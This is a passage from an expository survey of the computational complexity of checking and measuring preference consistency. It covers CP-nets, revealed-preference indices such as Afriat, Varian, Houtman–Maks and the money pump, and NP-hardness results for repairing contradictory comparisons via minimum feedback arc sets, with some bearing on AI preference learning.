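The hardness proof builds on a known result about planning. A planning problem consists of a start state, a goal state and a list of actions, each with preconditions and effects. Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether some sequence of actions leads from the start to the goal is PSPACE-complete. A preference rule works much like an action. When its condition holds, it allows a step that changes one feature to the preferred value, so a chain of improvements corresponds to a plan.

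Goldsmith and colleagues turn a plan into a cycle by adding an action that leads from the goal back to the start. Because the original actions might already form a cycle, the researchers also add a counter that every original action raises and only the new action can reset. They then split any action with several effects into smaller actions that each change one feature. The resulting rules contain a cycle exactly when the planning problem has a solution.

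The shortest plan and the shortest cycle can both have exponentially many steps. A cycle that long generally can't serve as a short proof of inconsistency, which is why the problem seems to lie beyond NP. Goldsmith and colleagues show that even when a CP-net's rules are consistent, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether they imply that one given outcome is better than another.

Forbidding circular dependence between features guarantees consistency. For example, if the preferred wine depends on the main course, the preferred main course can't also depend on the wine. But this restriction rules out some coherent preferences, including the first diner's, which no CP-net without circular dependence can reproduce.

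### A test that can only say yes

In *Checking Consistency of CP-Theory Preferences in Polynomial Time*, Rauer, Basu and Honavar give a fast consistency test that allows some circular dependence. The test applies to CP-theories, whose rules can also make some features less important than others. Such a theory can express a diner's preference for white wine with fish even if it means going without dessert.

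The test uses a small graph whose nodes are the features themselves. An arrow goes from wine to the main course if some rule about the main course has a condition on wine, and from wine to dessert if some rule about wine treats dessert as less important. The test then removes each arrow that represents only conditions and whose conditions all mention the same value. The whole theory is consistent if the remaining graph has no cycle and the rules never favour both values of a feature in the same situation.

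Erasing these arrows is safe because we can treat each rule as if its condition always held. Suppose the diner's only rules are to prefer white wine to red when eating fish, and meat to fish when drinking red wine. The two choices then depend on each other. But no rule covers the choice of wine with meat or the choice of main course with white wine, so ranking white above red and meat above fish in every meal satisfies both rules.

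The check takes a number of steps proportional to the number of features times the number of rules. It assumes that the rules never directly contradict each other about one feature. Verifying this is also fast when features have two values, but in general it is coNP-complete. (The class coNP is the mirror image of NP, with short proofs for "no" answers where NP has them for "yes".)

Failing the check does not show that the rules contradict each other. The coherent diner fails it because the rules about wine mention both fish and meat, and the rules about the main course mention both wines. The diner with the contradictory rules fails for the same reason, so the test cannot distinguish the two. Rauer and colleagues give another consistent example that fails their test but satisfies an older condition from Nic Wilson. However, checking Wilson's condition is itself coNP-complete.

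For rule sets that pass, Rauer and colleagues also construct a relation that a computer can evaluate for any two outcomes in polynomial time. This relation includes every preference the rules imply, and possibly some extra ones. Outcomes that nothing beats under it are therefore also unbeaten under the rules, though the method may miss other unbeaten outcomes. The work is purely theoretical, and it is unclear how many realistic rule sets would pass.

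The difficulty of checking consistency also depends on what a rule means. Under the "other things being equal" reading, "I prefer a non-stop flight" compares only flights that are otherwise alike. *Complexity Results in Optimistic/Pessimistic Preference Reasoning* (Bessiere, Coletta and colleagues, 2016) studies an optimistic reading, on which the best non-stop flight beats the best flight with a stop. Checking consistency is then NP-complete. It takes polynomial time if every rule is "strong", meaning that any non-stop flight beats any flight with a stop. But few travellers mean that, and a learner that used this reading for its speed would attribute to them preferences they never expressed.

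### Criteria in order of importance

Many people seem to compare options on the most important criterion first, moving to the next only if there is a tie. In a hierarchical preference model, several criteria may also share a level, and the person adds up an option's values on those criteria before comparing it with others. The learner knows how each option scores on each criterion, but not the hierarchy.

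*Towards Fast Algorithms for the Preference Consistency Problem Based on Hierarchical Models* (George, Wilson and O'Sullivan, 2024) uses an example with three desserts. The numbers are percentages of the recommended daily intake, and lower is better.

| Dessert | Calories | Sugar | Fat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple pie | 10 | 23 | 20 |
| Chocolate cake | 13 | 23 | 17 |
| Ice cream | 11 | 16 | 24 |

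Suppose someone strictly prefers ice cream to pie and finds cake at least as good as ice cream. No hierarchy with one criterion per level fits both statements, because putting calories or fat first favours pie over ice cream, and putting sugar first favours ice cream over cake. Adding fat and sugar together and ignoring calories does fit both. The totals are 43 for pie and 40 for each of the others, and lower totals are better, so ice cream beats pie and ties with cake.

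With one criterion per level, a greedy method finds a hierarchy whenever one exists. It repeatedly adds any criterion that does not count against a statement that is still tied, and it stops when no such criterion is left. The order in which it adds criteria does not affect which statements end up satisfied. The order can matter when criteria can share a level, because one group may use up a criterion that another group needs.

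Wilson, George and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Computation and Complexity of Preference Inference Based on Hierarchical Models*, study what a learner may infer from a person's stated preferences. A further preference follows if it holds in every hierarchy of criteria that fits the stated ones. Deciding whether it follows is coNP-complete once two criteria may share a level. The proof encodes a 3SAT formula by giving each variable one criterion for "true" and another for "false". The stated preferences ensure that any hierarchy that fits them but violates the further preference uses exactly one criterion from each pair, and that these choices form an assignment satisfying every clause of the formula.

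Inference takes polynomial time if each level has only one criterion, or if the learner knows in advance which criteria belong together and only has to find the order of the groups. For the general case, George and colleagues compared a standard integer-programming formulation with two recursive searches on synthetic data. The recursive searches were faster, and the gap widened quickly with problem size.

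A learner could also use a looser model, a weighted sum of the criteria. Any set of statements that fits a hierarchy also fits some weighted sum with extreme weights, and linear programming can find suitable weights in polynomial time. However, the learner can infer less, because more models fit the same statements and fewer further preferences hold in all of them.

### Several orderings for one person

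Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler's *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* formalised the idea that contradictory choices may come from different motives. A collection of orderings explains a person's choices if each choice is the best available option under at least one ordering. In a well-known example, a customer takes chicken when the menu offers chicken or steak tartare, but steak tartare when it also offers frog's legs. The frog's legs suggest a skilled chef, and two orderings explain the two choices.

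Pairwise comparisons cannot test this model. Any ordering and its reverse together explain every possible set of answers, because each answer agrees with one of the two. Only choices from menus of three or more options can contradict the model.

With such menus, *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior* (Demuynck, 2010) proves that deciding whether $K$ orderings are enough is NP-complete for every fixed $K$ of two or more. With $K = 1$, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The proof for two orderings uses a variant of 3SAT in which every clause must contain at least one true and one false variable. For each clause, the choices of $z_1$ over $z_2$, $z_2$ over $z_3$, and $z_3$ over $z_1$ form a cycle. Each choice corresponds to one variable in the clause, and additional menus force the first ordering to explain the choice if the variable is true and the second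 if it is false. If all three variables had the same value, a single ordering would have to contain the whole cycle, which is impossible.

In *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, Apesteguia and Ballester showed that finding the smallest number of orderings needed to explain a person's choices is NP-complete. They also describe the problem as a graph. Each menu is a point, with an arrow from one menu to another if the option chosen from the first was available in the second but not chosen there. The task is to divide the menus into as few groups as possible, none of which contains a cycle. If the data cover every possible menu, an algorithm can solve the problem in time only slightly longer than polynomial in the size of the data. But 15 options form more than 32,000 menus, so such data will be available for one person only when there are very few options.

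A person may also apply several criteria to a choice in sequence. In an example from Manzini and Mariotti, which Demuynck retells, an arbitrator first rejects any option that is worse for everyone than another, and then picks the fairest of those that remain. If C is better for everyone than A, A is fairer than B, and B is fairer than C, the arbitrator chooses C over A, A over B and B over C. These choices form a cycle, although neither criterion is cyclic by itself. Demuynck gives a polynomial-time test for whether two criteria can explain a person's choices when each choice is a single option, and shows that the problem is NP-complete for three or more criteria.

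### Random mixtures of orderings

The mixture model for variable answers allows any number of orderings. Economists call it the random utility model and also use it for populations where each person has one fixed ordering.

Researchers had long described testing whether choice frequencies fit a random utility model, which is a mixture of preference orderings, as NP-hard. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) appears to be the first publication to prove this in detail. The frequencies that fit the model form a many-sided solid whose corners are the single orderings. When the data cover all pairs, finding the corner that scores highest for given weights on the comparisons is the linear ordering problem, which is NP-hard. By a general theorem, a fast test of whether a point lies inside such a solid would give a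 fast way to find its highest-scoring corner. So checking whether frequencies fit a mixture is as hard as finding the single ordering that best fits conflicting comparisons.

Researchers can still run the test on moderately large problems, because a good solution needs only a few of the possible orderings. *Column Generation Algorithms for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Smeulders, 2018) applies this idea to purchases, including some problems with more than $10^{22}$ distinct patterns of rational choice. The algorithm finds the mixture of a few patterns that best fits the data, searches for another pattern that would improve the fit, and repeats until none exists. Most of the computational difficulty lies in that search. The algorithm was a considerable improvement on earlier work, in which two economists quoted by Smeulders had found it prohibitive to test 25 periods of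 purchases at once and had settled for eight.

Chang and colleagues speed up the search by representing an ordering as a path that begins with the empty set and adds one option at a time. Different orderings share many steps, and the method needs only one variable per possible step. For 25 options, that is about 420 million variables, compared with $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ orderings in a full list. Finding the best ordering to add becomes a shortest-path problem. On a dataset with 25 options, a complete statistical test took about 25 minutes, down from 57 hours. But each additional option slightly more than doubles the number of variables, and on a desktop with 32 GB of graphics memory the algorithms reach their limit at 24 to 35 options. Chang and colleagues also tested choices by two language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, and rejected the mixture model for both.

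Passing the test does not identify a person's motives. If someone choosing between any two of A, B and C picks each option half the time, an equal mix of the orderings ABC and CBA explains the data perfectly, but so does an equal mix of BAC and CAB. To keep a separate ordering for each motive, a learner would need other information, such as the context of each choice.

### Principles written in prose

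These results apply to AI systems that learn from written principles only to the extent that someone can express the principles as formal rules. *Checking Consistency of CP-Theory Preferences in Polynomial Time* appeared in a conference track on AI alignment in 2025, but its theorems concern rules about a fixed list of features. A developer who writes such rules can avoid the hard case by ordering the features so that each depends only on earlier ones, but this excludes preferences like the first diner's.

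Preferences described in prose must first be translated into data, and a language model that does this may introduce contradictions. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models that turn a person's written description of their preferences into data for a decision procedure. Given the same description, a model answers questions about single items and about pairs of offers, each combining an item with a price. The judgments were inconsistent because no single dollar value per item could account for the average answers to both kinds of question. A developer who checks only the original text for contradictions may therefore still train a system on contradictory data.

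## Measuring the degree of incoherence

A developer learns little from a failed coherence test, because one wrong answer is enough to fail it. Suppose someone compares every pair of fifty options and answers one question in a hundred wrongly. That makes about 12 wrong answers out of 1,225, and the person will almost certainly have a cycle somewhere and fail the test, as would someone who tossed a coin for every answer. A developer who asks more questions will also find fewer coherent people, even though nobody's preferences have changed, because each question is another chance to fail.

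In one set of supermarket records that economists often use, 396 of 494 households violate GARP, the condition that purchases must meet to fit some utility function. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum found that most of the violations in their food data were small. Once they allowed for errors, they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. Judging whether violations are small requires a measure of their size. The share of cyclic triples is one such measure for tournaments, and economists have proposed several indices for purchases that also use the prices.

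### Five indices on three purchases

*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example with three goods and three purchases. The table lists what the shopper spent each time and what the other two baskets would have cost at the same prices.

| Purchase | Spent | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 | Cost of basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | – | 8 | 15 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | – | 8 |
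| 3 | 15 | 12 | 13 | – |

Every alternative was cheaper than the chosen basket, except basket 3 at the first purchase. The data therefore contain three preference cycles: one between baskets 1 and 2, one between baskets 2 and 3, and a longer one in which 1 is preferred to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1.

Afriat's efficiency index weakens all the evidence by the same factor $e$, between 0 and 1. Purchase $k$ counts as a preference for basket $q_k$ over $q_s$ only if $p_k \cdot q_s \le e\, p_k \cdot q_k$. With $e = 0.95$, for example, an alternative counts only if it would have saved the shopper at least 5%. The index is the highest factor at which the contradictions disappear:

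$$e^* = \sup\{\, e \in [0,1] : \text{the weakened preferences satisfy GARP} \,\}.$$

In the example, basket 1 would have cost 7/9 of what the shopper spent on basket 2. When $e$ is just below 7/9, the only preference left is for basket 1 over basket 2, so the index is about 0.78. Some utility function then fits the data if we allow the shopper to overlook savings of up to 22%.

Varian's index gives each purchase its own factor $e_k$ and keeps these factors as close to 1 as possible, for instance by minimising $\sum_k (1 - e_k)$. Here, lowering $e_2$ to just under 7/9 is enough, because it removes both preferences revealed by the second purchase and so breaks all three cycles. The other two factors stay at 1, and the average factor is 0.93.

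The Houtman–Maks index is the size of the largest set $S$ of purchases that satisfies GARP, usually as a share of all $n$ purchases:

$$\frac{1}{n} \max\{\, |S| : S \text{ satisfies GARP} \,\}.$$

This amounts to restricting each $e_k$ to 0 or 1. Without the second purchase, the other two are consistent, so the index is 2/3.

The minimum cost index keeps all the purchases but ignores a set $B$ of the preferences they reveal. It is the smallest value of

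$$\frac{\sum_{(k,s) \in B} p_k \cdot (q_k - q_s)}{\sum_{k} p_k \cdot q_k}$$

for which no contradiction remains. The cheapest repair ignores the preference for basket 2 over basket 1, at a cost of 2, and over basket 3, at a cost of 1. Total spending is 35, so the index is 3/35, or about 0.086.

The money pump index measures what a trader could extract from a cycle of purchases $k_1, \dots, k_m$, as a share of the spending in that cycle:

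$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{k_i} \cdot (q_{k_i} - q_{k_{i+1}})}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{k_i} \cdot q_{k_i}}, \qquad k_{m+1} = k_1.$$

At the first prices, the shopper paid 3 more for basket 1 than basket 2 would have cost. At the second prices, the shopper paid 2 more for basket 2 than basket 1 would have cost. A trader who exploited both choices could collect 5 of the 20 spent, a share of 0.250. The cycle between baskets 2 and 3 gives 3/24 = 0.125, and the cycle through all three gives 7/35 = 0.200. Echenique and his co-authors recommend using the mean or the median over all cycles, which are 0.1917 and 0.200 in this example.

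| Index | Value in the example | Value for coherent data | Exact computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat | 0.78 | 1 | Polynomial |
| Varian (average factor) | 0.93 | 1 | NP-hard |
| Houtman–Maks | 0.67 | 1 | NP-hard, but polynomial with two goods |
| Minimum cost | 0.086 | 0 | NP-hard |
| Money pump, mean or median | 0.192 or 0.200 | 0 | NP-hard |
| Money pump, largest or smallest | 0.250 or 0.125 | 0 | Polynomial |

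### Why a common adjustment is easy

Lowering Afriat's factor $e$ can only remove preferences, so data that pass GARP at one value of $e$ also pass at every lower value. A computer can therefore approximate the threshold by repeated halving. Cherchye and colleagues turned this into an exact algorithm. A preference appears or disappears only when $e$ crosses one of the ratios $p_k \cdot q_s / p_k \cdot q_k$, and $n$ purchases have at most $n(n-1)$ of these. The algorithm sorts the ratios, tests the middle one, discards the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeats. For 1,000 purchases, this takes about 20 GARP tests. If each test uses the component method, the whole computation takes on the order of $n^2 \log n$ steps.

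The same idea works without prices if people grade the strength of each comparison, say from "slightly better" to "much better". A developer can look for the lowest grade where the comparisons graded above it contain no cycle.

Varian's index has a separate adjustment factor $e_k$ for each observation, and how far to lower one factor depends on the others. Cherchye and colleagues proved that minimising $\left(\sum_k (1-e_k)^\rho\right)^{1/\rho}$ is NP-hard for every fixed $\rho \ge 1$. In the limit as $\rho$ grows, only the largest adjustment matters, and the problem becomes that of computing Afriat's index, which is easy.

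### Why choosing what to drop is hard

The Houtman–Maks index requires a choice among $2^n$ sets of purchases. Cherchye and colleagues prove that this is hard by a reduction from the independent set problem, the problem of finding the largest group of points in a network with no links between them. They turn each point into the purchase of one unit of its own good at a price of 1. At that purchase, the goods of points linked to it cost almost nothing and all other goods cost 2. The shopper could therefore have afforded another point's basket exactly when the two points are linked, so each link becomes a pair of contradictory purchases. The largest coherent set of purchases then corresponds to the largest group of points without links.

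The reduction also shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to keep any fixed fraction of the largest coherent set. The minimum number of purchases to drop is easier to approximate. *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* (Boodaghians and Vetta, 2015) explains that a known algorithm drops at most on the order of $\log n \log\log n$ times as many as necessary.

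Even so, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant approximation ratio unless P = NP. When there are at least as many goods as purchases, shopping data can produce any directed graph, so the problem is the same as deleting the fewest points needed to remove every cycle from that graph.

Boodaghians and Vetta's main result is that finding the smallest set of purchases to drop takes polynomial time with two goods and is NP-complete with three.

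When there are only two goods, each basket the shopper buys is a point in the plane, on that purchase's budget line. The shopper prefers that basket to every other basket on or below the line. By an old theorem, every cycle then includes two purchases that directly contradict each other. Dropping at least one purchase from each such pair therefore removes every cycle. Choosing which purchases to drop is the Vertex Cover problem, with purchases as vertices and an edge between each contradictory pair.

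Vertex Cover is NP-hard in general, but these networks have a special structure. If basket X conflicts with both Y and Z, but Y and Z don't conflict with each other, then Y and Z must both lie to the upper left of X or both to its lower right. So in a ring of four or more baskets with no conflicts cutting across it, each basket has both neighbours on its left or both on its right. These two types must alternate around the ring, so the number of baskets is even. Boodaghians and Vetta use a similar argument to exclude the complementary pattern, where each basket conflicts with all the others except its neighbours in the ring. A 2006 theorem then implies that the network is a perfect graph, and polynomial-time methods for Vertex Cover on perfect graphs already existed.

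With three goods, budget lines become planes, and shopping data can encode a hard problem. Boodaghians and Vetta place the baskets on a sphere. Each budget plane cuts the sphere in a circle through the chosen basket, and the shopper prefers that basket to everything inside the circle. This construction can turn almost any arrangement of overlapping discs into shopping data. Boodaghians and Vetta use it to encode a version of 3SAT whose diagram can be drawn without crossing lines. Each variable becomes a ring of conflicting purchases, even in number. Dropping every second purchase breaks the ring with the fewest removals, and the two ways of doing so stand for true and false. Each clause becomes a triangle of conflicts, which requires dropping two of its three purchases. The third can stay only if the purchase it conflicts with in a variable's ring is dropped, which happens when that variable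 makes the clause true. Some assignment satisfies every clause exactly when it is enough to drop half of each ring and two purchases from each triangle.

The two-good case matters in practice. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, had people divide 100 tokens between two accounts in 22 rounds, and grouped the same people's supermarket purchases into meat and vegetables. The Houtman–Maks index is easy to compute for data like these, but the grouping hides contradictions in how people choose among kinds of meat.

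### Estimating the average money pump

With 25 purchases, there are about $1.2 \times 10^{12}$ potential cycles of length ten alone. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in a comment on the paper by Echenique and his co-authors, showed that the mean and median money pump index are hard to compute, while the maximum and minimum are easier. To test whether some cycle costs more than a share $r$ of its spending, one can subtract $r$ times the spending from the surplus on each arrow and look for a cycle with a positive total.

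Kader estimates the mean by sampling. The method puts the purchases in a random order, takes every unbroken stretch of that order, such as the third to the seventh purchase, and closes each stretch into a cycle with an arrow from its last purchase back to its first. It also adds the two-purchase cycle for every pair that is not adjacent in the order. This gives $(n-1)^2$ cycles, which form a basis, meaning that adding and subtracting them can produce every other cycle. The method keeps the cycles that violate GARP and repeats with new orders.

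A plain average would give short cycles too much weight. A cycle of two purchases appears in all $n!$ orders, while a given cycle of $j \ge 3$ purchases appears in only $j\,(n-j+1)!$ of them. Kader divides each cycle's contribution by this frequency. In the three-purchase example, the pairs appear in all six orders, and the cycle through all three purchases appears in three. Averaging over all six orders with these weights gives exactly 0.1917. Running totals along each order let the computer evaluate any stretch in a constant number of steps, so $K$ orders take $O(Kn^2)$ steps. As $K$ grows, the estimate converges to the true mean. The same samples also give the median.

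Kader applied the method to the 396 violating households, whose records cover 26 weeks and 375 goods. It took seconds and used an average of about 1,229 orders per household. The estimated mean index averaged 0.0607 across households. Using only cycles of up to four purchases, as Echenique and his co-authors did, gives 0.0610. Resampling the orders suggested an average bias of 0.0001.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. With 26 purchases, a given cycle of four appears in one order out of 3,900, and a given cycle of five in one out of about 72,000. If a household has very many long cycles, 1,200 orders may miss nearly all of them, and resampling the same orders can't reveal the missing cycles. Kader also found that the method gave exact results for 75 households whose largest and smallest costs coincide, but every cycle in those households has the same cost, so averaging any of them would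 give the right answer. Kader acknowledges that the method would need an impractical number of orders if violations occurred only in very long cycles, and argues that consumer data mostly contain short ones. If that is true, the estimates are good. If not, one can still rely on the smallest and largest costs, which averaged 0.034 and 0.094.

### An easy test with a hard index

Measuring how badly data fail a coherence test can be hard even when the test itself is fast. He and Hu gave a polynomial-time test for whether an ideal point can explain someone's answers to a repeated survey. They also proved that it is NP-hard to compute the corresponding Houtman–Maks index, which is the largest share of rounds that an ideal point can explain.

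The proof starts from $T$ purchases and builds a survey with $2T+1$ rounds. The first $T$ rounds reproduce the preferences among the purchases. In each of the other $T+1$, the respondent gives the highest possible answer to every question. Because these extra rounds outnumber the purchases, the largest consistent set must include them, which determines which way each constraint pushes the respondent. The survey's index, counted in rounds, is then the purchases' index plus $T+1$, so a fast method for computing the survey's index would give a fast method for computing the purchases' index.

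The survey in this proof has more questions than there are purchases. Seror (2026) introduced the method in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* and asked 469 French respondents only two questions about political priorities, in 19 rounds, each with its own constraint. Their average index was 0.82, so a typical respondent's answers fit one ideal point after dropping three or four rounds. Nineteen rounds have only 524,288 subsets, so a computer can try them all.

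### Integer programming

For larger data sets, the usual approach is integer programming, which optimises a linear objective subject to linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) computes Houtman–Maks indices this way. Each purchase $k$ gets a utility $v_k$ and a switch $\delta_k$, which is 1 if the solver drops the purchase and 0 if it keeps it. For GARP, one can restrict the utilities to the range from 0 to $n-1$ and minimise $\sum_k \delta_k$ subject to

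$$v_k \ge v_s + 1 - n(\delta_k + \delta_s)$$

for every strict preference for basket $k$ over basket $s$. Ties have the same constraint without the 1. If both purchases stay, the utilities must respect the preference. If either goes, the last term makes the constraint harmless.

A solver first lets the switches take fractional values and solves the resulting linear program, which is easy and gives a lower bound on the number of purchases to drop. It then fixes one switch at 0 or 1, solves each case again, and discards any case whose bound is no better than the best solution so far. In the worst case, it still has to solve exponentially many linear programs. The first bound from this formulation is also weak, never more than half a purchase, because setting all utilities equal and every switch to $1/(2n)$ satisfies every constraint.

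Even so, Kader notes that solvers are typically very fast on such programs. Programs of this kind also exist for the average Varian index and the minimum cost index. Solvers have taken less than three seconds on experimental data sets. The mean money pump index doesn't fit this approach, because it averages over all cycles and a solver finds a single best solution.

### Choosing an index for a data set

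Afriat's index is a good first screen for large data sets, but it depends only on the worst contradiction, so one careless purchase among a thousand can produce the same score as a thousand careless ones. Varian's index distinguishes these cases and also shows which purchases cause the contradictions.

The Houtman–Maks index suits data with a few gross errors, such as a rater pressing the wrong button. It needs no prices, so it also works for plain comparisons if one drops options instead of purchases. In the running example of five draft answers, all three cyclic triples include draft C, and dropping C leaves the other four drafts coherent. However, the index does not measure the size of a contradiction, so a purchase that is wrong by a cent counts as much as one that wastes half the budget.

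The minimum cost index depends on both the number and the size of contradictions. If all comparisons have equal weight, computing the index is the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is the standard formulation for repairing a set of comparisons.

The mean money pump index is easy to interpret, but it can fall when new contradictions are added. With only the first two of Kader's purchases, it is 0.250. The third purchase adds two more cycles, and the mean falls to 0.1917 because the new contradictions are milder than the old one. For a developer who wants to know how much a trader could extract from the worst cycle, the maximum is more useful, and it is also easier to compute. The result also depends on the definition of a money pump. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) discusses two definitions, which correspond to different kinds of utility maximisation.

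Ties cause trouble for every index. Suppose a loaf of bread costs 2 and a cheese costs 1, and a shopper buys four of each for 12 when two loaves and five cheeses would have cost 9. Later the prices are 1 and 2, and the shopper buys two loaves and five cheeses for 12, when the first basket would have cost the same. These purchases violate GARP, but Afriat's index is still 1, the same as for coherent data, because any reduction in $e$ removes the tie. The Houtman–Maks index is ½. If the first basket had contained slightly less bread and slightly more cheese for the same money, the data would have been coherent and the Houtman–Maks index would have been 1.

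Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, proved that this dilemma is unavoidable, because no index can both change continuously with the data and give a perfect score only to data that some continuous, increasing utility function fits. When measurements have rounding errors, a continuous index such as Afriat's or Varian's seems safer, since a tie may just be a result of rounding. In their application, Varian's index gave tighter bounds than the Afriat and Houtman–Maks indices on how much compensation households would need for drinking less soda.

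A good score may also mean only that the questions were easy to answer consistently. If a shopper's income changes but prices don't, the budget lines never cross, and even random purchases that use up the whole budget satisfy GARP. To check for this, researchers can simulate random choices from the same budgets and compare their scores with the shopper's.

Scores also do not reliably carry over from one kind of decision to another. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared 1,055 people's choices in the token experiment with their supermarket purchases and found no correlation between the scores on any of four indices. In a second experiment, with 302 people, scores on tasks about risk, sharing money and food were moderately correlated. A developer who screens raters with one type of question therefore has little reason to expect them to be equally coherent on a very different type.

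## Repairing an ordering by dropping the fewest comparisons

A learner needs an ordering to act on, and an index of incoherence doesn't provide one. The most direct way to get an ordering from contradictory comparisons is to drop some of them until no cycle remains. Dropping a comparison discards something the person said, so it seems sensible to drop as few as possible.

### The smallest repair

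A feedback arc set is a set of comparisons whose removal leaves no cycle, and a minimum feedback arc set is one with the fewest comparisons. Only comparisons inside a strongly connected component can be part of a cycle, so an algorithm can repair each component separately.

Reversing a minimum set of comparisons removes the inconsistency just as dropping it does, as *Parameterizing edge modification problems above lower bounds* (2015) notes for tournaments. After the set is dropped, some ordering fits all the remaining comparisons. Every dropped comparison must contradict that ordering, since otherwise the set would not be minimum, so reversing the dropped comparisons makes them fit too. The task is therefore to find the ordering that contradicts the fewest comparisons.

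Dropping the fewest comparisons gives a maximum-likelihood ordering if the person has an ordering in mind and answers each question wrongly with the same probability $p < ½$, independently each time. Under an ordering that contradicts $k$ of the $m$ answers, the probability of the data is $p^k(1-p)^{m-k}$, which is largest when $k$ is smallest. This argument does not apply if the cycles come from a change of motive or from pooling several people, because then no answer needs to be a mistake.

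In the running example, the cycles ABC and CDE share no comparison, so any repair must reverse at least two. Reversing one comparison from each cycle gives nine combinations. The combination must also break the remaining cyclic triple, ACE, so it has to include "C over A" or "E over C". Five combinations do, and all five work:

| Resulting order | Reversed comparisons |
|---|---|
| A B D E C | C over A, C over D |
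| A B E C D | C over A, D over E |
| A B C D E | C over A, E over C |
| B C A D E | A over B, E over C |
| C A B D E | B over C, E over C |

All five orders put A and B above D and E. But C comes first in one and last in another, so a program that returns a single best repair may rank C as the best draft or the worst, depending on how it breaks ties. Asking the person about A and C again would narrow the choice to two or three orders, since three put A above C and two put C above A.

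A repair must drop at least one comparison from every cycle, so the number of cycles in a set that share no comparisons is a lower bound on the size of the repair. Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*, recall that for tournaments with five options, the largest such set always gives the exact size of the smallest repair. With more options, this bound may be too low, and deciding whether it is exact for a given tournament is NP-complete.

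### Why the smallest repair is hard to find

Finding a minimum feedback arc set was one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp showed to be NP-hard in 1972. The proof starts from Vertex Cover, where every link in a network needs a chosen end. Each point $v$ becomes two options, $v_1$ and $v_2$, with $v_1$ preferred to $v_2$. Each link between $u$ and $v$ becomes two comparisons, $u_2$ over $v_1$ and $v_2$ over $u_1$. Together they form the cycle

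$$u_1 \to u_2 \to v_1 \to v_2 \to u_1.$$

Dropping "$u_1$ over $u_2$" corresponds to choosing the point $u$, and dropping "$v_1$ over $v_2$" to choosing $v$. Dropping one of the other two comparisons is never better. Any cycle that uses "$u_2$ over $v_1$", for example, must continue with "$v_1$ over $v_2$", because $v_1$ beats nothing else. The smallest repair therefore drops as many comparisons as the smallest vertex cover has points.

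The graphs in this proof leave most pairs uncompared, but the problem is still NP-hard when every pair is compared. This version, on graphs called tournaments, is known as Slater's problem, after the statistician Patrick Slater, who wrote about it in 1961. Its complexity remained open for more than forty years. Ailon, Charikar and Newman nearly settled it in 2005 with a reduction that uses random choices, and Alon and then Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo gave proofs without randomness soon afterwards.

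The random reduction starts with a hard graph on $n$ options and fills in the missing pairs without affecting the answer. It replaces each option with $k$ copies, so each original comparison becomes $k^2$ comparisons between copies, and it decides every other pair by a coin toss. Any ordering of the copies contradicts about half of the coin tosses, with a deviation on the order of $(nk)^{3/2}$. Contradicting one more of the original comparisons adds $k^2$ contradictions. If $k$ is much larger than $n^3$, this exceeds the variation from the coin tosses, so the best ordering of the copies gives the size of the smallest repair of the original graph. Mixing copies of different options doesn't help. Picking one copy of each option from a mixed ordering gives an ordering of the original options, and the mixed ordering contradicts $k^2$ times as many copied comparisons as these orderings contradict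 original ones on average.

### Approximation when comparisons are missing

It is easy to fit at least half of the comparisons, because either any given ordering or its reverse does so. Guruswami, Håstad and colleagues proved in *Beating the Random Ordering is Hard* that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a constant share above half. Under the conjecture, for every $\gamma > 0$, it is NP-hard to distinguish sets of comparisons where some ordering fits a share $1-\gamma$ from sets where no ordering fits more than $1/2+\gamma$.

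Now that the conjecture is a theorem, this holds whenever P ≠ NP. Even if some ordering fits 99% of a person's comparisons, no polynomial-time method can then guarantee finding one that fits more than 51%. An older result that Guruswami and colleagues cite did not need the conjecture, but only ruled out guarantees above 65/66 of the largest number of comparisons any ordering can fit.

The smallest repair therefore can't be approximated within any constant ratio. A method with ratio $C$ would drop at most a share $C\gamma$ of the comparisons in a graph of the first kind, but at least $½-\gamma$ in a graph of the second kind, so for small enough $\gamma$ it could distinguish the two kinds. The direct proof in the *OpenAI Math Collection* about deleting points from a directed graph gives the same result without Unique Games, because splitting each point in two, as in Karp's proof, turns that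 problem into one of dropping comparisons.

The best known polynomial-time method has an approximation ratio on the order of $\log n \log\log n$. It solves a linear program in which comparisons can be partly dropped, as long as the dropped fractions around every cycle add up to at least one, and then rounds the solution. With 1,000 options and natural logarithms, $\log n \log\log n$ is about 13. Ignoring the constant factor, the method could drop 13% of the comparisons when 1% are wrong. If 5% are wrong, the guarantee is useless because it allows 65% to be dropped, while taking the better of any ordering and its reverse drops at most half.

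Data with only a few comparisons per option are somewhat easier. Guruswami and colleagues cite an algorithm by Berger and Shor that always fits at least a share $½ + c/\sqrt{d}$ of the comparisons if no option appears in more than $d$ of them, where $c$ is a positive constant. Datasets on which one can hardly beat a random ordering must therefore contain options that appear in many comparisons. For $d = 3$, an algorithm by Newman fits at least 8/9 as many comparisons as the best ordering does, although finding the exact optimum is still NP-hard.

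In practice, developers may do better with methods that have no such guarantee. niplav cites a 2017 study by Sun and colleagues on extracting hierarchies from noisy taxonomies, in which an ensemble that combined several ranking techniques by voting usually removed fewer arrows than greedy approximations of the minimum feedback arc set.

### Approximation in tournaments

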